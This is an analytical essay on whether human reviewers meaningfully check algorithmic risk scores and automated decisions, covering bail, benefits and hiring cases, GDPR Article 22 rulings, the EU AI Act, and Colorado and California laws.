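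*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) compares how the law affected Black and white defendants. Before the law, similar shares of each group were released without money bail. Afterwards, the share rose to more than 35% for white defendants but only a little over 25% for Black defendants. Part of the gap arose because judges in whiter counties followed the new default more often. Among defendants with moderate scores, judges also overrode the default more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Stevenson measured detention rather than the type of bail and found no effect on racial disparities after accounting for regional trends. The studies agree that where a defendant appeared in court mattered, but they leave some doubt about how much the unequal overrides changed who stayed in jail.

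Kentucky's judges were far more independent than the Polish advisers, but their decisions were not necessarily better. If Albright is right, the judges sometimes exercised that independence by treating people with the same score differently by race, one of the harms that people hope human review will prevent.

When officials in Spain and Kentucky overrode the tool, they tended to move towards caution. Spanish officers raised risk levels and almost never lowered them, and Kentucky judges overrode recommendations to release. One likely reason is that a release or a low rating that ends in violence can be traced to the person who approved it, whereas nobody can show that a detained defendant would not have committed a crime. Polish advisers, whose managers discouraged changes, made hardly any. Where officials had room to disagree, they may have used it to avoid the error they would be blamed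 for, which need not be the error the tool makes most often.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green uses evidence like this to argue more broadly that all three kinds of policy in the survey fail. Of the 41 policies in the survey's 2022 journal version, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that an agency can escape a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a token human, and that officials who have discretion tend to use it badly. None of the policies defines "meaningful" involvement precisely, though they suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree, should understand the algorithm and should not rely on it too much.

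The evidence against those three conditions varies in strength. Reviewers in most high-stakes settings, including Kentucky's courts, already have the power to disagree, but this has not reliably improved decisions. Explanations of an algorithm's output are supposed to help reviewers understand it, but in some experiments they made people trust wrong advice more. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. London police officers using live facial recognition believed its matches three times as often as the matches were correct. In a later European Commission experiment, human overseers did not reliably stop biased advice from leading to discrimination.

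Green also thinks the task is badly conceived. Agencies usually buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to judge its predictions. This argument is persuasive when the reviewer has only the facts the algorithm used and can do no more than make another prediction from them, but it is weaker when the reviewer can see that the facts are wrong, as with a mistaken photograph in an immigration file. Green cites a study of such a case in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff using a risk score overrode many of the algorithm's errors. A technical fault had miscalculated some of the scores, and the staff could see other information about the families. Human review may therefore work better for checking inputs than for reassessing risk.

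Green also argues that oversight rules do harm by making a poor tool look safe. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016 let judges use COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. The court worried about the tool's accuracy and fairness, and answered those concerns by pointing to the judge's discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and if it is allowed to, the concerns that the judge's discretion was supposed to settle return.

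In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when such a system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on control-room staff who had been working with misleading instruments.

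Green reports a Detroit case that closely fits this description. Police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and the police disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. "What failed was a horrible investigation," the police chief said on television. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators did cut corners, but the chief and the vendors chose to give them a system with that record, and the requirement to check each match helped make the failure look like the investigators' alone.

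Green would put the burden on the agency before it adopts a tool:

1. The agency asks whether the use is acceptable at all. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, however well people supervised them.
2. It asks how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is poor, people should decide alone.
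3. If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency tests the combination, first on lay people in a laboratory and then on the officials who would use it. It adopts the tool only if decisions improve and the officials can do the checking expected of them.
4. It publishes its case, and the public or an elected body approves or rejects the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts already requires its city council to approve surveillance technology in this way.
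5. After adoption, it keeps watching how officials use the tool, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

The proposal deals well with *Loomis*, where nobody had to show that a judge's discretion would correct the score. A laboratory test would be less useful for Poland, because it would not include a manager who forbids overrides. Only monitoring after adoption would be likely to reveal that problem. VioGén is the hardest case because, if Spain cannot show that officers catch its mistakes, suspending it might leave women with less protection than they have now. Its ratings appear to separate women in more danger from women in less, and AlgorithmWatch found almost nobody outside the far right who thought Spain would be better off without it. Green would let an algorithm assist people where research shows a benefit. That would favour keeping VioGén if officers make better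 decisions with it than without it, even if they add little to the score.

### What agreement could mean, and what else reviewers are for

Officials who rarely override a tool may be rubber-stamping its scores, or they may agree with it because it is usually right. An override rate alone cannot show which. The second possibility is a problem for guidance that, as Green notes, treats very frequent agreement as a sign that the decision was really automated. If a tool is wrong in 3% of cases and an agency expects its staff to change 5%, at least two of every five changes would replace a right answer with a wrong one.

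Agencies could test the reply with their own records if they kept the tool's original score, the official's change and what happened next. Spain is the best placed of the four. Among women given the same risk level by VioGén, its interior ministry could compare those whose level an officer raised with those whose level was left unchanged. If the women whose level was raised suffered more violence despite the extra protection, the officers were seeing something the software had missed. If they suffered less, the result would be ambiguous, because either the protection worked or the officers had raised the level for the wrong women.

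The same test is harder to apply elsewhere. A Kentucky defendant whom a judge keeps in jail has no chance to miss a court date, so nobody can tell whether the judge was right to overrule the tool. In Poland, an analyst would need to know whether a person would have found work with a different kind of help. For IPIC, the Home Office would first have to define a correct recommendation, which is not obvious when the tool is only used to choose whose case comes up next.

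In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) share much of Green's diagnosis, and warn that lawmakers often add a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses without asking how the two will work together. But they point out that correcting errors is only one of the jobs a person might do. A human decision-maker can also give reasons that make a decision more legitimate, treat the person concerned with dignity, be someone to hold responsible, or usefully slow the process down. On this view, an official who never improves the accuracy of a score might still be worth having.

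Each of these jobs needs its own arrangements, however, and requiring a signature does not guarantee any of them. An official who is there to protect a person's dignity needs time to listen to that person. One who is there to justify the decision has to give reasons to the person it affects, but IPIC's written reasons stay inside the Home Office and cover only rejections. According to Privacy International, people whose cases went through IPIC received no information about how it was used. In Spain, only 35% of the women Eticas interviewed knew their own risk level. An official can hardly show respect for someone through a review that the person knows nothing about. Elish's objection applies to accountability, because naming a responsible official is fair only if that official had the time and power to decide otherwise.

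Override records can't show whether a reviewer served any of these other purposes. An adviser in Poland might have left a profile unchanged and still explained it patiently, but in the national statistics that interview would have looked the same as one in which the adviser never looked up from the screen. Agencies could find out part of the answer by checking whether people learned of the score, got a chance to respond and received reasons, and by asking them whether they felt that anyone had listened.

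## European data protection law and the test of meaningful involvement

The tribunal that ended Poland's profiling of job seekers did not have to decide whether the advisers were making decisions at all, but that question matters under European data protection law. Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the refusal of a benefit or an online loan application. The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer, since a decision in which a person takes part may fall outside the restriction.

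### What an organisation avoids by adding a reviewer

In *Explaining automated decision-making*, Rijo (2026) traces the restriction on automated decisions to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from judging a person's behaviour by automated processing alone. The EU adopted a general version in 1995 and carried it over into the GDPR. Under Article 22, an organisation may leave a significant decision entirely to a machine only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Other articles require it to disclose that it makes such decisions and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved".

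A lender avoids these duties if a clerk takes a real part in each refusal, although the rest of the GDPR still applies. The lender saves money by having the clerk spend less time on each case, and it is the first to judge whether the clerk's part is large enough. If the lender decides that the clerk does enough, it has no duty under these articles to explain the software's logic, and an applicant who doesn't know that software scored them has little reason to dispute that judgment.

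### The regulators' test

The EU's data protection authorities tried to close this loophole in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. They wrote that an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement", a line that the Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). A reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The British regulator, the ICO, lists similar criteria in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Together, the two documents suggest a five-step test.

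1. Identify the decision and its effect. A card machine that rejects one type of payment card is applying a rule that a human set in advance, so the ICO does not count the rejection as the system's decision. Software that evaluates someone's rental history and then blocks a lease does make a decision.
2. Find a person who considered this particular case before the result took effect. Designing the software doesn't count, and neither does typing in the data. Spot checks help only the people whose cases someone checked.
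3. Ask what that person took into account. The relevant facts may include some that the software never had. The Dutch authority gives the example of a misplaced comma that makes a sum look fraudulent, which a human would quickly recognise as a typing error.
4. Ask whether the person could have changed the result. This requires authority, and also enough understanding of the system to notice when it is wrong. In an Austrian case that the Dutch authority cites, a court required the organisation to train and instruct its reviewers so that they would not adopt the algorithm's results uncritically.
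5. Ask whether the person used that authority to judge the case. The ICO tells organisations to keep a record of how the human was involved.

If the answer is no at any step from the second to the fifth, the decision is likely to count as solely automated, whoever signed it. An organisation can prepare for most of these questions with job descriptions and training certificates, but the last one depends on how reviewers behave. In 2019 the ICO suggested that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output, according to *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) on the law blog Data Protection Report. The second condition protects reviewers who usually agree with an accurate system and can explain why.

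Neither regulator sets a numerical threshold for meaningful involvement. The Dutch authority writes that there is no ideal review time because it depends on the context. It asks organisations how many cases each reviewer handles in a day and whether they require a minimum number, and warns that such targets may leave reviewers too little time.

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the test in April 2023, in a case that four drivers brought against Uber. They wanted to know how the company had decided to deactivate their accounts. Uber replied that its Risk team in Kraków had investigated every case by hand after receiving a signal of possible fraud. If a human had really made the decisions, Uber would not have had to explain any automated logic to the drivers.

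According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the case, the court found that Uber had not shown that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after the first warning and temporary block, then used that conversation to decide whether to make the deactivation permanent. *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that Uber had wrongly refused information to three of the four drivers, and that there was not enough evidence of a wrongful refusal for the fourth.

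Uber lost this point for lack of evidence, so the ruling doesn't establish what the people in Kraków did. Some of them may have investigated carefully without leaving records that Uber could produce. But the court expected Uber, which held the records, to show that its review was real. If a company must prove substantive review to rely on it, missing records count against the company. The patients suing Cigna are in a weaker position, because they learned how fast its doctors worked only from leaked documents.

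On the same day, the court ruled on a similar request from drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company. According to WageIndicator, their request included Ola's "fraud probability score", the "earning profile" it kept on each driver, and information about how it allocated journeys. One question was whether these decisions affected drivers significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. The court ordered Ola to explain how it used the scores and profiles in automated decisions about work. Such decisions can be harder to notice than an account closure, and a driver who gets fewer good journeys because of a score may never know that a decision was made.

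In August 2026 the Dutch authority imposed the largest penalty under Article 22, for a plainer breach. It fined Uber €824,990,000 over incidents between 2018 and 2022, after complaints from 171 French drivers. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber had automatically suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud or for low customer ratings, and had permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, which cooperated in the case, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention".

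Uber has appealed. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. For the temporary suspensions, the regulators found no reviewer whose work they had to assess, so the fine is a poor guide to how much a company might be fined for using a token reviewer. Other companies could learn more from the dispute over permanent deactivations, because Uber says that people made those decisions.

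### When a score is already the decision

A company can also split a decision between two organisations. SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores lenders use to assess applications, argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The EU Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. Rijo explains that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank or landlord receiving it "draws strongly" on it.

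The court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank about the logic of a score that the bank had not calculated, while the agency that had calculated it would not have to explain it. The court closed the gap by looking at how far the outcome depended on the score. If a low score almost always leads to a refusal, the agency's scoring counts as a decision even when a clerk at the bank signs every refusal.

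Whether a bank draws strongly on an agency's score is a different question from whether its review meets the regulators' test. Suppose a clerk reads every file carefully, has full authority to disagree and still follows the score in 97 cases out of 100 because it is usually right. The bank's review may well be substantive, but a court could still find that the bank draws strongly on the score and apply Article 22 to the agency. That seems reasonable from the applicant's point of view, since the score largely determined the result, but it makes careful review less useful as a legal defence. The Court of Justice set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, so lenders and agencies have to guess.

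The same reasoning might have covered the Polish profiles, which advisers almost always accepted, although a properly drafted law could still have authorised them.

Rijo reports that in February 2025 the court also ruled that an organisation must explain to people the procedure and principles it actually applied in such decisions. An organisation that wants to withhold something as a trade secret must submit that claim to a regulator or a court instead of refusing to answer. Three months later an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply an explanation that met this standard. These rulings make the test of human involvement easier to enforce, because most people discover an automated decision by asking for their data.

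### The Dutch consultation

The guidelines leave many decisions to whoever designs a review process. In March 2025 the Dutch authority published *Meaningful Human Intervention* as a consultation document. It lists questions for organisations under the headings of people, technology, process and governance. The authority stresses that the document is not a checklist.

Several of the document's examples concern reviewers who have formal authority but can't use it. In one, a manager gets an automatic alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that the system has named the wrong person, but nobody has explained how to correct it. The document also reports that advisers in the Polish case received a handbook saying the system recorded every change, and that one recalled a trainer warning staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". Record-keeping is part of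 the regulators' test, but here it discouraged advisers from disagreeing with the system. The authority warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm.

The document proposes some ways to keep reviewers thinking:

- Reviewers make several decisions before seeing the algorithm's output, and the organisation compares the two.
- The software and the reviewer assess different things. At a delivery company, for instance, the software might select complaints by the customer's rating while a person judges whether the complaint is specific and serious enough to act on.
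- The organisation mixes randomly chosen people into the group that the algorithm flagged, so that reviewers cannot assume there is something wrong with every case.
- It deliberately introduces misleading data or wrong outputs and checks whether reviewers notice.

The last of these is the seeded error again, but the random cases are also useful as a measurement. If reviewers confirm suspicions about as often among random people as among flagged ones, either the algorithm is picking at random or the reviewers are confirming whatever they are sent. The drawback is that some people come under review for no reason, which is hard to justify if the review is intrusive.

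*Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) summarises, without names, the comments the authority received from public bodies, companies, foundations and academics. Some respondents argued that meaningful intervention is impossible when nobody can explain the data and algorithm to the reviewer in understandable terms, as with machine learning that searches for complex patterns. If they are right, every significant decision based on such a model would be solely automated, however hard the reviewer worked. The authority is more cautious in its own document, which mentions techniques under development that may give enough insight. The objection also seems too strong for errors in the inputs, since a reviewer can see that a fraud model has misread a comma without understanding how the model works.

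In their comments on the regulator's practical advice, other respondents warned that organisations may blame individual reviewers for errors that result from wider choices. They also warned that the reviewers' presence can make a system look legitimate while making it harder to hold anyone to account. Elish and Green make much the same complaint. Some respondents suggested involving people earlier, rather than having them review the algorithm's finished decision.

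The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens published its finished guidance in July 2025. Its announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), says the guidance doesn't settle when an outcome counts as a "decision" or when it affects someone significantly. The authority planned to work on the question of significant effects that year. Respondents had asked for guidance on both questions, and after SCHUFA, what counts as a decision is at least as important as the quality of the review.

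### The British definition

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The word "meaningful", which in the EU comes from the regulators' guidelines, is now in the British statute. The Act also changed the consequences of failing the test.

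| | EU | UK since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the "meaningful" test | Regulators' guidelines | Article 22A |
| Solely automated significant decisions | Prohibited, as regulators read Article 22, unless a contract, a law or explicit consent permits them | Generally permitted with safeguards |
| Decisions using sensitive data, such as health | Only with explicit consent or for a substantial public interest | Only with explicit consent, or where a contract or law is combined with a substantial public interest |
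| What the person can ask for | Human intervention, a chance to give their view and to contest the result, where the decision rests on contract or consent | Information, a chance to give their view, human intervention and a chance to contest the result |

The European Commission has since tried to stop Article 22 from being read as a prohibition, according to Rijo, so the gap between the two systems could narrow.

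Anyone applying the British definition must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The ICO says profiling is often so complex that a reviewer struggles to explain or challenge the result. A parallel provision for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018, as amended), uses the same definition but covers only decisions with an adverse effect.

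The ICO's guidance on automated decisions is still a draft, published on 31 March 2026 and open for consultation until 29 May. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in the year, and the ICO will withdraw its older guidance only then. Regulations in force since May 2026 also require the ICO to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. That code was still to come in November, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026).

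### What recruiters did with low-scoring applicants

On the day it published the draft, the ICO released a study of how employers use automated recruitment tools. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, reports that more than 30 employers took part voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. The tools score each candidate for "fit" based on written applications, skills tests and similar material, and recruiters set the weights for qualities such as adaptability.

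Most of the employers thought their tools only supported decisions. They generally told hiring managers to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and to select candidates for the next stage by hand. On paper, this meets much of the regulators' test, because a person with authority looks at the output and chooses.

The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. Managers rubber-stamped the low score in some cases and did not intervene at all in others. Employers could not consistently show how they had kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when many people applied. The way employers described the task may have contributed. A manager asked to pick candidates for interview can do so without opening the files at the bottom of the list, and those candidates are then rejected.

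An average review time would be misleading for the manager described earlier, who read the green applications and only glanced at the red ones, because the test applies to each person's decision separately. Suppose 1,000 people apply, and the manager spends ten minutes on each of the top 200 and three seconds on each of the other 800. The average is about two minutes per applicant, which looks reasonable for a first screening, but 800 people have received no meaningful review.

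The study is better evidence of how employers organise review than of how often it fails. The ICO uses words such as "generally" and "frequently" and gives no counts, review times or override rates. The employers volunteered, so they may not be typical. If they were more confident of their compliance than others, practice elsewhere could be worse, but the study cannot test this. It also doesn't measure how many good applicants the tools rejected, or how many of them a careful manager would have kept in the process. It makes no comparison with recruiters who work without scores, who might also skim most of a large pile of CVs. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and talent professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, which reported that 37% of respondents fully automated rejections.

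The ICO gives employers two choices. They can make sure that every candidate gets meaningful review, or they can accept that the decisions are automated and apply the safeguards. In a hypothetical case with 5,000 applications, reviewing each one for six minutes would take 500 hours. If the employer automated the rejections instead and 200 people asked for human review, reviewing each of those for 15 minutes would take 50 hours. The employer also has to inform candidates and handle their objections, but automating may still save a lot of time. It might also use reviewers' attention better, if many of the candidates with something to correct do object.

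British law has thus reduced the advantage of pretending to review, because most automated decisions no longer need human involvement to be lawful. Pretending is still the cheapest choice for a company that expects nobody to check, since spending three seconds on each applicant costs almost nothing and lets the company avoid the safeguards for automated decisions. People who don't know about the software, or don't expect an appeal to help, will not ask for a human review.

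### How much the test should cover

Critics can fairly object that a test of "no meaningful involvement" leaves too much outside these rules, because it treats a decision as either solely automated or not, although a score can influence a reviewer to any degree. An applicant whom software rejects outright can ask for an explanation and human review, but an applicant whose file a manager read for two minutes with a red warning beside the name may get neither under these articles. The warning could still have determined the decision, since people give too much weight to the first piece of information they see. The Dutch authority cites research in which people were more likely to judge something a risk when the algorithm displayed a risk score.

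Official figures suggest how many decisions fall into this middle ground. The ICO's impact assessment for the draft guidance, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), reports that only 1% of British businesses handling digital personal data said in 2024 that they used automated decision-making. The ICO adds that many organisations describe their systems as "decision support" and infers that many systems retain some human involvement. The recruitment study published alongside the draft guidance found employers using the same description for tools that in practice made the decisions. In finance, 55% of AI uses involved automated decision-making but only 2% were fully autonomous, so the legal position of many of the rest may depend on how much the people involved actually do. In another survey cited in the assessment, 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its output and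 67% reported significant checking. These figures are self-reported, and the recruiters in the study also believed that their managers were reviewing.

Selection for inspection also raises difficulties. In advice from October 2024, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that officials may use automated risk selection without a specific law if a person then meaningfully assesses each case. It also required them to investigate and address the risk of discrimination beforehand and to repeat the assessment periodically. Review after selection can clear someone the software wrongly flagged, but by then the person may have had to answer questions and produce documents. The Dutch authority recognises that further investigation can affect someone significantly. The reviewer also never sees people the software should have flagged but didn't.

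There is still a good case for a narrow test. Software plays some part in many decisions about people, so a broad rule would cover cases that few would call automated. In an example from the ICO, a clocking-in system reports an employee's repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. A narrow test also gives companies more reason to provide meaningful review, because doing so exempts the decision from the restrictions, as long as regulators can tell meaningful review from token review.

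Automated decisions aren't always worse for the people concerned. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) points out that they can be quicker and more consistent, and that an organisation can audit and improve the criteria. The Dutch authority warns that reviewers bring their own biases, and Kentucky's judges may be an example. A law that increased human involvement in every decision could make some decisions less fair.

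Both sides have a point, partly because Article 22 attaches several consequences to one test. The case for a narrow test is strongest for the prohibition, since few people would want to ban every decision that a score influences. It is much weaker for the right to know about the score and dispute it. A legislature could keep the prohibition narrow and give that right to anyone whose result depended substantially on a score, even if a person also reviewed the case. Rejected job applicants could then point out a mistake without first proving that the manager hadn't read their file.

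## Laws that spell out the reviewer's powers and tasks

Article 22 of the GDPR left regulators and courts to work out how much a reviewer must do. Three newer laws specify more of this in their text. The EU's AI Act lists what a human overseer must be able to do, and a Colorado act of 2026 defines "meaningful human review". California's SB 947 requires employers to have a person corroborate a computer's output before they rely on it to discipline or dismiss someone. None of these duties was in force in early December 2026; Colorado's take effect in January 2027, California's in July 2027 and the AI Act's in December 2027.

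### The EU AI Act's list of abilities

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which builds a high-risk system, and the deployer, which uses it. High-risk systems include those that employers use to hire, evaluate or dismiss people. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

1. understand its capacities and limits,
2. remain aware of automation bias,
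3. interpret its output correctly,
4. disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all, and
5. stop the system.

Article 26 requires the deployer to choose competent, trained overseers with enough authority and support, follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. An employer must also tell workers and their representatives before it starts using such a system on them.

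Article 14 mostly covers what an overseer must be able to do, so a company could comply with it even if its overseer rarely did any of those things. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) argues that a regulator can observe that a company has named and trained an overseer, but can hardly observe whether that person is really able to override the system. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, calls naming and training a poor proxy for that ability. Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This figure doesn't show that the AI made the clinicians worse overall, since they may have made fewer errors in total.

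The Act sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces on a camera feed with a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose each of them catches 60% of false matches. If they work independently, a false match gets past both 16% of the time, compared with 40% for a single reviewer. If the second person trusts the first, the figure stays at 40%. Under the Act's preamble, one of the two may be the system's operator, and automatic log entries may be enough to record the checks. An inspector who finds two confirmations logged a second apart could learn little about whether either person looked at the faces.

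The two-person check does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these fields can do great harm, as the wrongful arrest in Detroit shows. Speed also matters more there, since a suspect may leave while the police look for a second reviewer.

The main high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Bauer reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate, the new date is 2 August 2028. Bauer expects that until then contracts will determine whether human oversight is real, if anything does. A vendor might promise to pay its customer if the oversight fails, but a court may refuse to enforce a payment far above the customer's actual loss.

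### Colorado's review on request

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced an AI law of 2024 that never took effect. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" decisions about employment, housing, credit, insurance, education, health care and public benefits. Someone who gets an adverse decision may ask for "meaningful human review" by a person with authority to approve, modify or override it. This reviewer must:

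- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available,
- have training in how to conduct the review,
- not "default to the system output", and
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limits, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

The first and third requirements concern what the reviewer does, which Article 14 of the AI Act largely does not specify. A reviewer who has full authority but never opens the file breaks Colorado's rule.

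The company owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), proposed on 11 August, list seven factors for deciding what is reasonable, including the size of the harm, whether it is reversible, the cost of the review and the supply of qualified reviewers. The company must prove with specific evidence that a review would be unreasonable. If the decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic human need, the rules presume that review is reasonable. A company can rebut this by showing that the review is impossible or could not change the outcome. It may be hard to show that a review could not change the outcome without looking at the case, so a company that wants to refuse a review may have to do part of one.

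The proposal also deals with the pressure that kept Polish advisers from changing profiles. Upper management may not steer the reviewer, and the company must protect the reviewer from retaliation. Where feasible, the reviewer must be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did.

Other parts of the proposal require less. In one example, a shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card, and the customer asks for a review. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was below the cut-off and confirms the refusal. Under the proposal, this reviewer need not examine the underlying evidence. This seems to conflict with the act's requirement that reviewers consider primary evidence, and it would let a company check the software instead of the customer's case.

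The proposal also treats a full reversal of a decision as a sign that the review was meaningful. A reversal proves that the reviewer had the power to disagree, but a reviewer could reverse decisions carelessly. At a public hearing in October, participants disputed whether to judge a review by its independence and quality or by whether it changed the outcome, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026). Judging by outcomes would give companies a reason to reverse a few decisions that cost them little to change, and would give no credit to a reviewer who studied a correct decision and upheld it.

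The department revised the proposal in October and adopted final rules on 19 November, so the wording may differ from August's. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted version still lists factors such as harm and cost and makes the company prove that a review would be unreasonable. Enforcement may start late because the AI company xAI is challenging the act in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the rules' adoption to ask the court to block the act, and the attorney general cannot enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

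### California's duty to corroborate

California's governor vetoed a broader bill in 2025, objecting to its "unfocused notification requirements" and "overly broad restrictions", according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026). He signed its successor, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), sets different duties depending on how heavily an employer relies on an automated system.

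- An employer may never rely solely on the system to discipline or dismiss someone.
- An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person cannot do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.
- An employer that relied primarily on the output must also tell the worker so in writing, state that a person corroborated it, and describe the worker's own data on request.

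The act suggests sources of corroboration, including supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work and interviews with witnesses. The law firm CDF Labor Law, in *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), tells employers that a manager will need to review such sources. The act is more lenient, because it also accepts "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS [automated decision system] output". A manager can therefore corroborate a low productivity score by looking at the figures that produced it.

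According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, a stricter earlier version required a reviewer to carry out an "independent investigation" whenever the output merely assisted the decision. It also barred employers from using customer ratings as the only or main data for such decisions, whereas the final act mentions online customer reviews as possible corroboration.

### A warehouse worker flagged for dismissal

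Suppose a warehouse uses software that predicts from past shifts how many items a worker should collect per hour. It recommends dismissing a worker whose rate has been far below the prediction for three weeks. The rate is low because the worker's handheld scanner failed to record some items and because the worker spent two shifts training a new colleague, but the software has no data on either. A manager sees the recommendation next to a chart of the worker's hourly totals.

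| | EU AI Act | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties start | 2 December 2027 | 1 January 2027, enforcement on hold | 1 July 2027 |
| Does the law apply? | Yes, if the software counts as AI | Yes, if the recommendation materially influenced the dismissal | Yes, with the duty to corroborate if the employer relied primarily on the recommendation |
| When must a person review? | While the system is in use | After the dismissal, if the worker asks | Before the dismissal |
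| What record remains? | System logs, for at least six months | Under the August proposal, the reviewer's identity and training, time stamps, the evidence available and written reasons | A notice telling the worker that a person corroborated the output |
| What could an inspector check? | The overseer's training, authority and ability to override | Whether the reasons fit the evidence, and how fast the reviewer worked | What the employer used as corroboration |
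| Minimum review time | None | None | None |

The AI Act covers this software because it evaluates workers and is used in decisions to dismiss them. If the warehouse switched to software that applied a fixed rule written by its staff, such as flagging anyone below 80 items an hour, the new software might not count as AI under the Act. The American definitions are broader. California's includes "data analytics", and Colorado's covers most technology that processes personal data to produce a score or recommendation. An employer in either state would gain little from Cigna's argument that its software only compares codes.

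Under the AI Act, the manager must be able to reject the recommendation, but Article 14 doesn't require the manager to check the scanner's repair log or call the supervisor. If the provider's instructions required employers to check for faulty equipment before acting on a low rate, Article 26 would oblige the warehouse to follow them. The quality of the review may therefore depend on instructions written by the company that sells the software, which has reason to keep its product cheap to use. The logs would probably record the recommendation and could record an override, but they need not show what the manager looked at. An inspector could learn more by giving the manager an old case with a known scanner fault and watching what the manager does.

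The dismissed worker can also ask the warehouse to explain the part the software played. If the explanation includes the low hourly rate, the worker could point out the fault, but only after losing the job.

In Colorado, too, the warehouse can dismiss the worker before a review. Under the August proposal, the worker could wait up to 30 days for a notice, 45 for the data behind the recommendation and another 45 for the result of a review, or 120 days in total. The employer would have to suspend the dismissal during the review "where possible". A worker who already knows about the scanner could skip the request for data.

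The worker's explanation could decide the case. If the worker reports the scanner fault and the training shifts, the reviewer would have to consider important information that the software lacked. If the worker writes only that the dismissal is unfair, the reviewer might do what the reviewer of the store card did and confirm that the software worked as designed and that the rate was too low, even though the data was bad.

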